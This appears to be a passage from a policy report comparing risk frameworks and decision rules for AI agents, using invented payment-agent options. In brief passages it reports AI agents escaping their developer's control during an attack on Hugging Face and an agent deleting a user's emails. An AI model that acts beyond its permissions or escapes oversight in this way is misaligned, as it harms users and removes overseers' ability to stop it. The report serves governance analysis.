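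Open weights make agents harder to trace and undermine registration. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* relies on unregistered agents being turned away by the few companies that can afford to train large models, but an operator with its own copy of a model can ignore those companies.

Keeping weights closed gives a lot of power to the developer and to any government that can give it orders. DeBardeleben describes how, in 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, which was offered only to trusted organisations. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. After the government lifted the restriction, Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved American organisations.

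The suspension shows that a developer can stop a closed model quickly. It also cut off users who had done nothing wrong and had no say in the decision. The owner of a bakery whose payment agent depended on one of these models would have had to pay her suppliers by hand or find another model. The same control allows a developer to keep a profitable but dangerous model running, and outsiders may not be able to inspect it. The developer of a closed model is easy to find, but it is accountable only if a court or regulator can make it explain itself and face consequences.

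Nobody seems to have measured whether agents do more harm with open models than with closed ones. Developers still have reason to be cautious about publishing a model's weights, because they can always publish later but can't take the weights back once they have. This matters most for models that could cause a catastrophe. For a small model that can do little damage, the benefits of outside scrutiny and of not depending on one company may well outweigh the loss of control.

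### Trade-offs and improvements

A given technology and budget limit how much protection people can get from two risks at once. Wiener calls this limit the "risk protection frontier". Reducing the force of an airbag is a move along the frontier, because it saves more children but fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could save more of both, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" outcome.

Most of the measures for agents also have a crude form that reduces one harm but increases the other, and a more careful form that can reduce both. The careful form usually requires more resources, and some of the designs below are untested.

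| Measure | Real trade-off | Design that can improve both | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | An employee approves everything in seconds. The firm has a name to give, but she stops little and may take unfair blame. | She reviews only risky actions, with independent information and the power to stop the agent. The operator stays liable. | Staff time and delays |
| Identity tags | Anyone can read the owner's name. Victims can find owners, but users lose privacy and the agent is no safer. | Banks and websites check the agent's permissions. A registrar can cancel the tag and reveals the owner only to authorised people. | A powerful registrar and some forged tags |
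| Legal personality | Victims can sue the agent, but its owner escapes part of the liability and the agent may gain a reason to resist control. | Only ownerless agents qualify, and they must deposit money and accept shutdown before they can trade. | Owners may hide, and shutdown may fail |
| Compensation fund | Victims get paid, but equal contributions give firms little reason to take care. | Contributions rise with risk, and the fund investigates each failure. | Inspections and higher fees for risky firms |
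| Model weights | Publication lets outsiders examine the model, but nobody can withdraw it. | The developer hosts the model and must give independent investigators access. | Power stays with the developer and its government |
| Reversible actions | None, if clients can accept a delay. | The agent holds large payments for a day and keeps a record that the operator can use to cancel and explain them. | Slower payments |

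## How do existing risk frameworks treat the two harms?

A firm deciding how tightly to restrict an agent can consult a risk framework, which classifies or scores AI systems. Several frameworks for agents appeared in 2025 and 2026, and they treat accountability differently. Some count it towards the score, so a responsible owner can offset the risk from a dangerous agent. Others make it a separate duty or assume it is already in place.

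### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph developed the "canine agentic framework", which rates an AI system on its dangerousness and its "domesticity". They borrowed it from medieval English law, which had different rules for tame dogs, dangerous dogs with owners, foxes and wolves.

| Class | Dangerousness | Domesticity | Examples | Treatment |
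|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | High | Air Canada's chatbot; New York City's MyCity chatbot | The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims. |
| Pit bull | High | High | Military AI; software that ranks emergency patients by urgency | Regulators watch it closely, and the owner is liable. |
| Fox | Low | Low | MJ Rathbun; an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed | People mostly tolerate it. Its creator is liable only for malice or extreme carelessness. |
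| Wolf | High | Low | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | Regulators keep it away from anything dangerous. Courts might treat it like a corporation, and a fund might pay its victims. |

Weinstock and his colleagues do not necessarily want to exterminate powerful ownerless agents the way medieval England set out to exterminate its wolves. In the Harvard Gazette, Weinstock recalls the story that wolves domesticated themselves by behaving well at the edge of the village, where people fed them. Websites could similarly offer agents access in exchange for good behavior. A shop might let an agent without an owner's tag look at its goods but not buy them, and a bank might refuse it entry.

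Weinstock uses "domesticity" to mean both an agent's relationship to a responsible party and how far people can control it. With dogs, the two usually go together, because the person holding the lead can also be sued. They did not in the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped control although the company behind them was known. Those agents were pit bulls if domesticity means having an owner, but wolves if it means being controllable. Harvard Magazine presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario.

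If the agents were classed as pit bulls, OpenAI would pay for the damage and regulators would examine how it contained them. The remedies for wolves include compensation funds and liability for the agent itself, which make sense when nobody can trace an owner. In this case, they could shift the cost from OpenAI, which can pay, to an industry pool.

Splitting domesticity into control and accountability gives the framework a third axis and eight classes instead of four.

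| | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, with an answerable party | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot | Pit bull: a hospital's triage software |
| Uncontrolled, with an answerable party | No clear class: the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails | No clear class: OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face |
| Controlled, with no answerable party | No clear class: a dead owner's shopping agent with an unbreakable spending cap | No clear class: an agent that an anonymous thief directs |
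| Uncontrolled, with no answerable party | Fox: a forgotten agent that posts spam | Wolf: a runaway agent that drains strangers' accounts |

The four new classes need different remedies. OpenAI's agents needed better containment, which a tag naming their owner would not have provided. The dead owner's shopping agent already has a firm limit, so its customers need a fund that pays refunds. The thief controls the agent well and uses it to steal, so the police need a way to trace him.

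Weinstock could answer that control belongs under dangerousness, since an agent that nobody can stop is more dangerous than one that somebody can stop. Domesticity would then mean only having an owner, two axes would be enough, and the Hugging Face agents would be classed as pit bulls. This repair is reasonable, but it would hide some useful information. A wide-ranging agent under close supervision and a narrow one that nobody watches could get the same danger rating, although the first needs fewer permissions and the second needs a supervisor.

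The framework also has no cut-off between low and high danger. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. Among the three payment agents, Option A has wide permissions and an insured operator, which makes it a pit bull. Options B and C have narrow permissions but can handle money up to a limit, so their categories depend on whether any access to money counts as dangerous. If it does, C, which has a known operator, is a pit bull, and B, which has no operator, is a wolf. Otherwise, C looks like a Pomeranian and B like a fox. Even as a fox, B could be useless, because a bank that requires an owner's tag would refuse its payments.

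### AURA's weighted sum

A numerical score can distinguish between agents that a two-by-two table groups together. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a score for each action an agent is about to take, such as paying an invoice. A language model lists the relevant circumstances, called contexts, and the types of risk, called dimensions. It then gives each pair of context and dimension a risk score s between 0 and 1. People can correct the list and the scores.

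The total, γ, is a weighted sum:

γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_c|d × s_c,d)

Here u_d is the weight of dimension d, and p_c|d is the weight of context c within that dimension. The context weights within each dimension add up to 1. Dividing γ by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100.

Suppose the payment agent is about to pay a new supplier at night. The assessor gives irreversibility a weight of 2 and lack of accountability a weight of 1. For irreversibility, the new-supplier context has a weight of 0.75 and a score of 0.8, and the late-hour context has a weight of 0.25 and a score of 0.4, so the weighted score is 0.7. The operator is insured, so lack of accountability scores 0.1 in both contexts. γ is then (2 × 0.7) + (1 × 0.1), or 1.5, and the final score is 100 × 1.5 ÷ 3, or 50.

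Under the sample thresholds Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, the agent may act on its own below 30. Between 30 and 60 it needs safeguards, such as a request for confirmation, and from 60 upwards it must refer the action to a person. Option B has no operator to receive the referral.

AURA treats accountability as one dimension among many. Satta Chiris and Mishra compared 11 frameworks and report that all of them cover accountability or governance, although their summaries of the frameworks use the word "accountability" for only four. They suggest giving half the total weight to core dimensions, 40 per cent to industry-specific ones and 10 per cent to action-specific ones. If the five most widely shared dimensions split the core half equally, accountability gets 10 per cent of the total. Replacing a perfectly accountable operator with a completely unaccountable one would then add only 10 points.

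There is little evidence that AURA works. Satta Chiris and Mishra describe one sample case, in which an agent is about to submit a sign-up form to an untrusted website. The action scores 58, just below the threshold for referral, so the agent pauses to confirm the user's email address and identity. They claim that this reduces unintended registrations and data leaks but give no figures. They also acknowledge research showing that language models are unreliable at judging risk, which is why they want people to review uncertain scores.

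### TrustX ARC's highest score

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) relies on an agent's worst score instead of the sum of its scores. ARC is for organisations assessing agents they have built. An assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 12 dimensions, including its authority to act, the number of people it could harm, how reversible its actions are and how sensitive its data is. The assessor also records the agent's autonomy on a five-level scale, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch.

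An agent with any score of 3, or an autonomy level of L5, goes into Tier 3, the highest. An agent whose highest score is 2 goes into Tier 2, and one that scores 1 on everything usually goes into Tier 1. A group of agents takes the highest tier of any member. Tier 1 calls for basic documentation and logs, Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 adds measures such as outside validation and reports to regulators.

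Liu and colleagues also use an average, which they believe helps separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but under their own rules it makes no difference. An average of 1.5 or more moves an agent up to Tier 2, but any agent with an average that high has at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out Tier 1.

The rules put most agents near the top of the scale. Leaving the autonomy level aside, there are 531,441 (3¹²) possible sets of scores, of which one leads to Tier 1, 4,095 to Tier 2, and the rest to Tier 3. Real agents are not spread evenly over these sets, but Liu and colleagues score seven types as examples and place four in Tier 3 and none in Tier 1. They accept that critics may find this too restrictive, and reply that early warnings help developers add safeguards.

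The examples are hypothetical profiles, and one of them shows how much the scores depend on the assessor. Liu and colleagues describe commerce agents as executing purchases and payments. On their scale, an agent with full authority to execute transactions should score 3 for action authority, but they give the commerce agent a 1, the score for agents that can only read or advise. Correcting that score alone would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. They name subjective scoring as a limitation but do not report having several people score the same agent, which would be a simple way to measure the problem.

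None of ARC's 12 dimensions covers who owns an agent. "Control authority" refers to an agent's control over other agents, not to who owns it. The opening form records the agent's name, identifier, industry and region, but Liu and colleagues don't list an owner among its fields. This omission is understandable when a firm assesses its own agent, because the firm is the owner, but it makes ARC a poor guide to agents that no longer have an owner.

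Option A would be in Tier 3 because it can pay anyone. Option B would also be in Tier 3 because nobody can intervene while it runs, but nobody could arrange the outside validation or send the reports. Option C is harder to place because its payment limit might keep its action authority at 2, while its connections to clients' machines and banks could score 3 for system reach. A strict assessor would therefore put all three options in Tier 3.

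Huang and colleagues checked their loss-of-control score in a limited way, by comparing it with failure rates in simulated scenarios. Neither AURA nor ARC has had even that kind of check. Someone could test both frameworks by scoring agents before deployment and then counting the agents' failures.

### Can an accountable owner offset a dangerous agent?

When a risk score adds lack of accountability to danger, it can give the same total to agents that hardly anyone would call equally risky. In a simplified example, an assessor rates both from 0 to 1 and averages the ratings. An agent that could black out a city scores 1 for danger but 0 for lack of accountability, because a wealthy, well-known company answers for it. A forgotten agent that posts a daily weather report scores 0 for danger and 1 for lack of accountability. Both agents get an overall score of 0.5.

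The weights can also decide which option looks safer. The scores below are invented, and higher numbers are worse.

| | Danger | Lack of accountability | Total with equal weights | Total with 75% of the weight on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 70 |
| Option B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 65 | 47.5 |
| Option C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 25 |

A and B tie when danger has 60 per cent of the weight. Assessors who give danger less weight will prefer A, and those who give it more will prefer B, even if they agree on every fact. C does best whatever the weights, because it is at least as good as the others on both dimensions.

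Harmless features can hide a danger in the same way. If an agent scores 1.0 on one of ten equally weighted dimensions and 0.1 on the other nine, its average is 0.19, or 19 points. Under AURA's sample thresholds, it could go ahead without asking anyone. AURA partly addresses this by also calculating how unevenly the scores are spread and recommending a review of the outliers when the average is low and the spread is high. Users can add rules that block particular actions, such as large transfers, whatever the total. But these protections work only if somebody sets them up.

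Liu and colleagues believe that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. This is convincing for catastrophic or irreversible harm, because compensation from a company would not bring back the dead, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

The case is weaker for ordinary financial losses. If an insured operator refunds a client's $500, the refund does offset her loss. Adding points is still the wrong method, because accountability is worth more to her when she has more to lose. In a sum, it adds the same number of points for the weather agent as for an agent that can empty her account. Estimating her loss before and after refunds, as in the earlier comparisons of the payment agents, avoids this problem.

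Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025) come closer to this in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, which analyses trust, risk and liability separately. They assign liability using either a table of everyone's role in a task or a test of who caused the harm and could have foreseen it. They argue that liability should rise with risk, so that the people responsible have a reason to manage it. However, they also argue that a more trustworthy agent needs fewer accountability mechanisms and fewer measures to contain risk, which reintroduces a form of offsetting. A firm could reasonably review a proven agent less often, but if it also cancelled the insurance, a client would have less protection when the agent eventually failed. Mo and colleagues illustrate the framework with a hypothetical agent that makes phone calls, but do not test the framework.

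### Singapore's separate duty

Official frameworks usually keep accountability out of the risk score. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026 and revised in May, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to first assess an agent's risks and limit them. Once an organisation has approved the deployment, it should make people accountable by dividing responsibilities among its own staff and its suppliers. Accountability is therefore a separate duty, and fulfilling it does not excuse an organisation from limiting the agent's risks.

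The order could cause trouble if a firm approved an agent and only then learned that the supplier refused all responsibility. IMDA reduces this risk by including traceability in the first step, where organisations give agents identities and control their access. The revised version also lists the use of third-party products as a risk factor, so a careful firm would probably check the supplier's terms before approving an agent.

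IMDA separates two aspects of control that the canine framework treats as one. An agent's "action-space" is what its tools and permissions let it do, and its autonomy is how freely it decides what to do. Option B has a small action-space but no human involvement while it runs. Option A has a large action-space, and its autonomy depends on how many payments its operator wants to approve.

The revised version also advises organisations to track how often their staff overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. For example, an employee who approves every payment within three seconds is probably not reading the invoices. These records help show whether the person named as accountable has any real control.

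The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers firms that use other people's agents as well as those that build their own. A bakery that used Option B would therefore be accountable for any harm the agent did to others, with no supplier to share that accountability. If an agent has neither a supplier nor an organisation using it, nobody is in a position to follow the framework's advice.

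### The EU's duties for each role

The EU's AI Act is binding and classifies most systems by their intended use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for any of eight sensitive areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

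The breadth of an agent's permissions does not determine its risk class. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps common types of agent to the laws that apply to them. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. One that processes invoices and triggers payments generally is not, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. Data-protection law still applies to it. The high-risk rules would therefore usually not cover any of the three payment agents, even Option A, which can empty a client's account.

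A provider can't always avoid those rules by describing its product narrowly. Under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer is not enough if the provider's materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Option A could become high-risk if its operator advertised it for any office task, including sorting a dental practice's job applications.

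The Act handles accountability by giving separate duties to the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the finished system and the deployer. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must normally help it comply. In practice, a high-risk system can't be lawfully sold without an identifiable provider, because somebody has to complete the assessment before the system reaches the market. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

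Gardhouse and colleagues report that when no provider can be found, authorities can in some circumstances ask online services or other third parties to cut off access to a system. That might work on Option B if the network got its model from a company's servers, but not if it ran its own copy. The makers of the tools that agents use are often known but fall outside the Act's main roles, so the Act leaves their responsibilities largely to contracts. Victims can't sue under the Act, although other EU laws may help them. Enforcement of the Act therefore depends on public authorities, and the EU's AI Office had only about 125 staff in late 2025.

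A voluntary code of practice adds detail for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess four risks in every such model: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must test the model with tools, as part of an agent, and compare the results with risk levels set in advance, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict the model or withhold it.

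Under the criteria Gardhouse and colleagues describe, a provider could not use its wealth or insurance to justify an unacceptable risk of losing control, which rules out offsetting for the gravest harms. But providers make most of these judgements themselves, with some help from outside evaluators, and Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this discretion could weaken the limits. The code also does little to distinguish A, B and C, which could all run on the same model.

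California and New York apply their new AI safety laws to large developers instead of classifying each system by its use. This avoids arguments about what an agent is for, but as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, it leaves out powerful agents from small firms. It also does nothing about an agent whose developer nobody can identify.

### NIST's advice to organisations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Like Singapore's, it is voluntary. It has four functions: "map" identifies risks, "measure" assesses them, "manage" deals with them, and "govern" sets the policies and responsibilities for the other three. Accountability falls mainly under "govern", where senior managers take responsibility for decisions about risk. It also supports control, because the framework recommends assigning someone to switch off a system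 that does not behave as intended.

The framework produces no score or class. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, although NIST advises stopping development or deployment when risks are unacceptable, such as catastrophic ones. A firm could therefore accept Option A if it decides it can tolerate an occasional loss of $10,000. Option B does not fit the framework, because nobody could be given the job of switching it off. A client could at most cut off its access to her own account.

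NIST wrote the framework before agents were in wide use, and is now working on agents separately. In 2026 it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports international standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity. One part of the institute asked for information on agent security by 9 March, and another for comments on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also planned sessions with people from finance, health care and education.

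Security research is mostly about control. Records of identity and authorisation, such as Weinstock's proposed tags, can help with both control and accountability. Standards would make these records easier to check, but would not force anonymous operators to use them.

### The three options compared

The AURA row in this table uses the invented scores from the two-dimension example, first with equal weights and then with 75 per cent of the weight on danger.

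| Framework | Role of accountability | Option A: wide permissions, known operator | Option B: narrow permissions, no operator | Option C: narrow permissions, known operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine framework | Part of domesticity | Pit bull | Fox, or wolf if any access to money is dangerous | Pomeranian, or pit bull on the same condition |
| AURA | A score | 50 or 70 | 65 or 47.5 | 20 or 25 |
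| TrustX ARC | Taken for granted | Tier 3 | Tier 3, with nobody to apply the controls | Tier 2 or 3 |
| Singapore's framework | A separate duty | Acceptable with tighter permissions and approval of large payments | Well limited, but the client has no supplier to share responsibility | Acceptable |
| EU AI Act | Duties for each role; a precondition for high-risk systems | Usually not high-risk | Usually not high-risk, and its provider's duties may fall on nobody | Usually not high-risk |
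| EU code of practice | A duty of the model's provider | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| NIST's framework | A separate duty | Depends on the firm's tolerance for risk | Poor fit, because nobody can switch it off | Easiest to justify |

No framework ranks C below A or B, so a client who can afford C has little need of the frameworks. They are much less helpful to a client choosing between A and B. ARC may put both in the same tier, the AI Act usually treats them alike, and AURA can favour either. The advice from Singapore and NIST tends to favour A, mainly because A has an operator who can follow it. Having such an operator is a good reason to expect fewer repeated failures under A, but it is little help in estimating how much a client could lose in the first failure.

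The client could still use ARC's 12 dimensions as a checklist for what an agent might damage, and follow IMDA's advice to check who has accepted responsibility for it. She would then have to estimate how often the agent fails and what share of a loss she is likely to recover, two numbers that the canine framework, AURA and ARC do not require.

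## Which decision rule should choose between the two harms?

Two regulators who agree on every estimate for Options A and B can choose differently if they combine the estimates in different ways. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when nobody knows which estimate is right. Some rules require probabilities, some require only a list of possible outcomes, and some set limits that no benefit can justify crossing.

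### An illustrative example

The following example uses invented figures throughout. The payment service now has 100,000 small firms as clients, and a regulator has to decide which design to allow. As before, A has wide permissions and an insured operator, B has narrow permissions and no operator, and C has narrow permissions and a known operator. A shared fault that took $500 from every client would cost $50 million, so even an agent with a $500 limit could do that much harm. The regulator calculates each design's yearly loss as

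Loss = p × $50 million × (1 + λu)

Here p is the yearly probability of the $50 million failure, and u is the unanswered share of the harm, which nobody explains, repairs or pays for. She sets u at 0.1 for A and C and 0.9 for B. She also gives unanswered harm an extra weight, λ (lambda). If λ is 0, accountability matters only where it affects p. If λ is 2, each dollar of unanswered harm counts as three dollars. She leaves deterrence out of λ because an operator's extra care already lowers p.

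She does not know p exactly, so she considers three possibilities, which decision theorists call states of nature:

- Tests right: the agents fail about as often as their tests suggest.
- Risk understated: the agents are more dangerous than the tests suggest, especially with wide permissions.
- Repair needed: a fault appears that only an operator would repair, so B keeps failing.

The table gives p and the yearly loss in each state when λ is 2.

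| | Tests right | Risk understated | Repair needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2%, $1.2m | 6%, $3.6m | 2%, $1.2m |
| Option B | 1%, $1.4m | 1.5%, $2.1m | 6%, $8.4m |
| Option C | 1%, $0.6m | 1.5%, $0.9m | 1%, $0.6m |

If the tests are right, A's loss is 0.02 × $50 million × (1 + 2 × 0.1), or $1.2 million. B fails half as often in that case, but its loss is larger because no one answers for most of the harm it causes. The two losses are equal when λ is about 1.43.

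C has the smallest loss in every state, so it "dominates" A and B. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose a dominated option. But the table leaves out the cost of C's staff and insurance. The regulator still has to decide how much C is worth, and whether to choose A or B if C costs more than that.

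### Expected loss

To find an option's expected loss, she multiplies its loss in each state by the probability of that state and adds the results:

Expected loss of option a = Σ_s π_s × L(a, s)

Here π_s is the probability of state s, and L(a, s) is the loss from option a in that state. If she gives "tests right" a probability of 50 per cent, "risk understated" 45 per cent and "repair needed" 5 per cent, the expected loss is $2.28 million for A, $2.07 million for B and $0.74 million for C, so she would choose B over A.

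Minimising expected loss uses everything the regulator believes about how likely each state is. If her probabilities are good and she applies the rule to many separate decisions, she will on average lose less than with any other rule. The rule also has a theoretical defence in a 1954 proof by the statistician Leonard Savage. He showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility, which here means minimising expected loss. Manski points out that such theorems are a way to interpret a pattern of choices, not a prescription for making them. They do not supply realistic probabilities.

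The rule's main weakness is that it depends on those probabilities. If the probability of "repair needed" rose above about 7.5 per cent, with the increase taken from "risk understated", A would have the lower expected loss. A regulator could not determine from any incident record whether the true figure is 5 or 8 per cent. Manski calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude".

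An expected-loss rule can also fail when harms are extreme. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering methods to advanced AI, notes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. A design with a one in ten chance of catastrophe and one with a one in a billion chance would then have the same infinite expected loss, so the rule could not distinguish between them.

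Probabilities can be more useful when someone keeps updating them. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that gives an AI system less authority as evidence about its behaviour becomes less favourable, and more as the evidence improves. The policy worked as intended in simulations where the researchers controlled how reliable the AI system was, but a regulator has to infer reliability from incidents and tests.

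### The worst case and the worst regret

The mathematician Abraham Wald studied a rule that needs no probabilities, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. The regulator finds each option's largest loss in any state, then picks the option for which that loss is smallest:

Minimax loss: choose a to minimise max_s L(a, s)

A's largest loss is $3.6 million and B's is $8.4 million, so she chooses A. This protects her against bad guesses about the probabilities, which is an advantage when the evidence is as thin as it is for agents.

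Savage objected to the rule's pessimism in a 1951 review of Wald's book. The regulator would have to choose A even if the probability of "repair needed" were one in a million, although B would then almost certainly do less harm. A stricter version of the rule, which considers the failure itself instead of its yearly average, does even worse. The weighted loss would be $60 million for both A and C, so she would be indifferent between them even though A fails at least twice as often.

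Savage suggested looking at regret, the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss available in the same state:

Minimax regret: choose a to minimise max_s [L(a, s) − min_d L(d, s)]

Here d stands for any of the available options. With only A and B available, the regrets are:

| | Tests right | Risk understated | Repair needed | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | $1.5m | 0 | $1.5m |
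| Option B | $0.2m | 0 | $7.2m | $7.2m |

The regulator again chooses A. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker may have to pay. A regulator who promised to compensate for her own wrong choice would owe at most $1.5 million a year if she chose A and $7.2 million a year if she chose B.

Minimax regret ignores losses that no available option could have avoided, so it tends to be less cautious than minimax loss. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on models that combine the climate and the economy, describes minimax loss as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so.

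Under either rule, the regulator still makes a rough judgement of probability when she decides which states are credible enough to list. If she left out "repair needed", both rules would favour B. Dominitz and Manski stress that the chosen action can change markedly with the list of states.

Regret is also flawed because an option that nobody would choose can change how it ranks the others. Suppose that in another problem with two states, Plan X loses $1 million in the first state and $5 million in the second, while Plan Y loses $4 million and $3 million. X's worst regret is $2 million and Y's is $3 million, so X wins. Then someone proposes Plan Z, which loses $9 million in the first state and nothing in the second. Z's worst regret is $8 million, so it isn't chosen. But because Z loses nothing in the second state, it raises X's worst regret to $5 million. Y's stays at $3 million, so Y now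 wins. A company could exploit this by proposing a design it never meant to build.

If the regulator can allow both A and B, minimax regret favours a mixture. Manski shows how to calculate it for two medical treatments when nobody knows which is better. If losses are proportional to the number of clients, the same method would put about 17 per cent of clients on B (1.5 ÷ 8.7) and reduce the worst regret from $1.5 million to about $1.24 million. However, the clients on B would bear far more unanswered harm than the rest, so assigning anyone to B without their consent would be hard to justify.

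Researchers have also used regret to train AI systems. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing the policy whose expected regret is smallest under the worst possible mix of training environments. If this works, it lowers p for every option but does not affect u.

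### Limits on tolerable risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), starts by setting limits on risk. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, except for exceptional reasons. Broadly acceptable risks usually need no further action. In the tolerable region between them, people may run a risk for its benefits if they keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

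HSE puts the upper limit for the yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. HSE also proposes treating an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. These figures are guidelines, and HSE adjusts them to public concern.

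In the tolerable region, the test comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. An owner may refuse a precaution only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert. The precaution is therefore compulsory unless its cost exceeds d × its benefit, where d is greater than 1. In the example, replacing B with C would reduce the expected loss by $1.33 million a year. If d were 3, the regulator would require C unless its extra cost over B exceeded about $4 million a year. The regulator should be careful about combining a high d with a high λ, since each adds caution to the same figure. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that any risk a measure transfers to other people counts against its benefits.

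If the regulator sets a ceiling of 5 per cent on p in every state, she rules out A, which reaches 6 per cent if the tests understate the risk, and B, which reaches 6 per cent if a repair is needed. C passes because it never exceeds 1.5 per cent. If she instead applies the ceiling to the average over the three states, A and B also pass, with averages of 3.8 per cent and about 1.5 per cent.

A ceiling on p also does not account for who answers for the harm. She could add a second limit, on the yearly unanswered loss, p × $50 million × u. In the worst state this loss is $300,000 for A and $2.7 million for B, so a limit of $1 million would rule out only B. With two limits she would not need λ, but she would have to defend two numbers instead of one.

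The best argument for limits is that everyone is entitled to some basic protection, however much others would gain from removing it. HSE acknowledges the objection that such limits may rest on unrealistic worst cases and so lead to protection at disproportionate cost. Limits also do not rank the options that meet them. If no option meets them, the clients must keep paying suppliers by hand, which also has risks.

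AI developers have promised limits of this kind. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 seek to define thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The results are still vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that most thresholds are qualitative or based on a model's capabilities. For example, "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon is a real concern, but the phrase doesn't specify an amount that anyone could enforce. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes eventually expressing risk tolerance as probability times severity. It notes that developers currently set their tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, so most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

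Many developers instead look at marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use different baselines, and the choice of baseline can change the result. If paying suppliers by hand had a 4 per cent yearly chance of the same loss, A's 3.8 per cent would look like a small improvement. With C as the baseline, A would look about three times as dangerous.

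### Multi-criteria scoring

The regulator may care about things that have no obvious price, such as privacy or the chance of getting an explanation. A multi-criteria score, such as AURA's, is a weighted sum of an option's points on several criteria:

Score of a = Σ_i w_i × x_i(a)

The best argument for the method is that it makes the weights public, so people can dispute them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' safety plans against 65 weighted criteria. In its section on risk analysis, setting a risk tolerance has 35 per cent of the weight, and one developer scored only 4 per cent on it. The evaluation explains each low score, so the developer can see what to change.

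*CORTEX* (2025), a composite risk score for AI systems, gives 35 per cent of its default weight to likelihood times impact and 15 per cent to governance. Users can adjust the weights to suit their appetite for risk, but a firm could also adjust them until its preferred option scored best.

Scoring can reverse a ranking arbitrarily, as well as let a good score on one criterion offset a dangerous one on another. Many methods rescale each criterion so that the best listed option gets 0 and the worst gets 100. Suppose the regulator gives 60 per cent of the weight to average p and 40 per cent to the unanswered share, with lower scores better. A scores 60 and B scores 40, so B wins. If she then lists a careless design with a known operator and a 20 per cent chance of failure, A's score drops to about 8 because its p is small compared with the new design's. B's score stays at 40, so A now wins,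 although neither agent has changed. A fixed scale prevents this, but she then has to justify its endpoints.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making reverses the usual order of analysis. An assessor normally estimates what will happen and then picks the best option for that forecast. Under this method, she starts with the options and looks for the conditions in which each one fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The procedure has five steps:

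1. Agree on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
2. Calculate how each option performs in many different futures.
3. Find the conditions that separate its successes from its failures.
4. Change the options to remove those weaknesses, and test them again.
5. Choose signs to monitor, and decide in advance how to respond to each.

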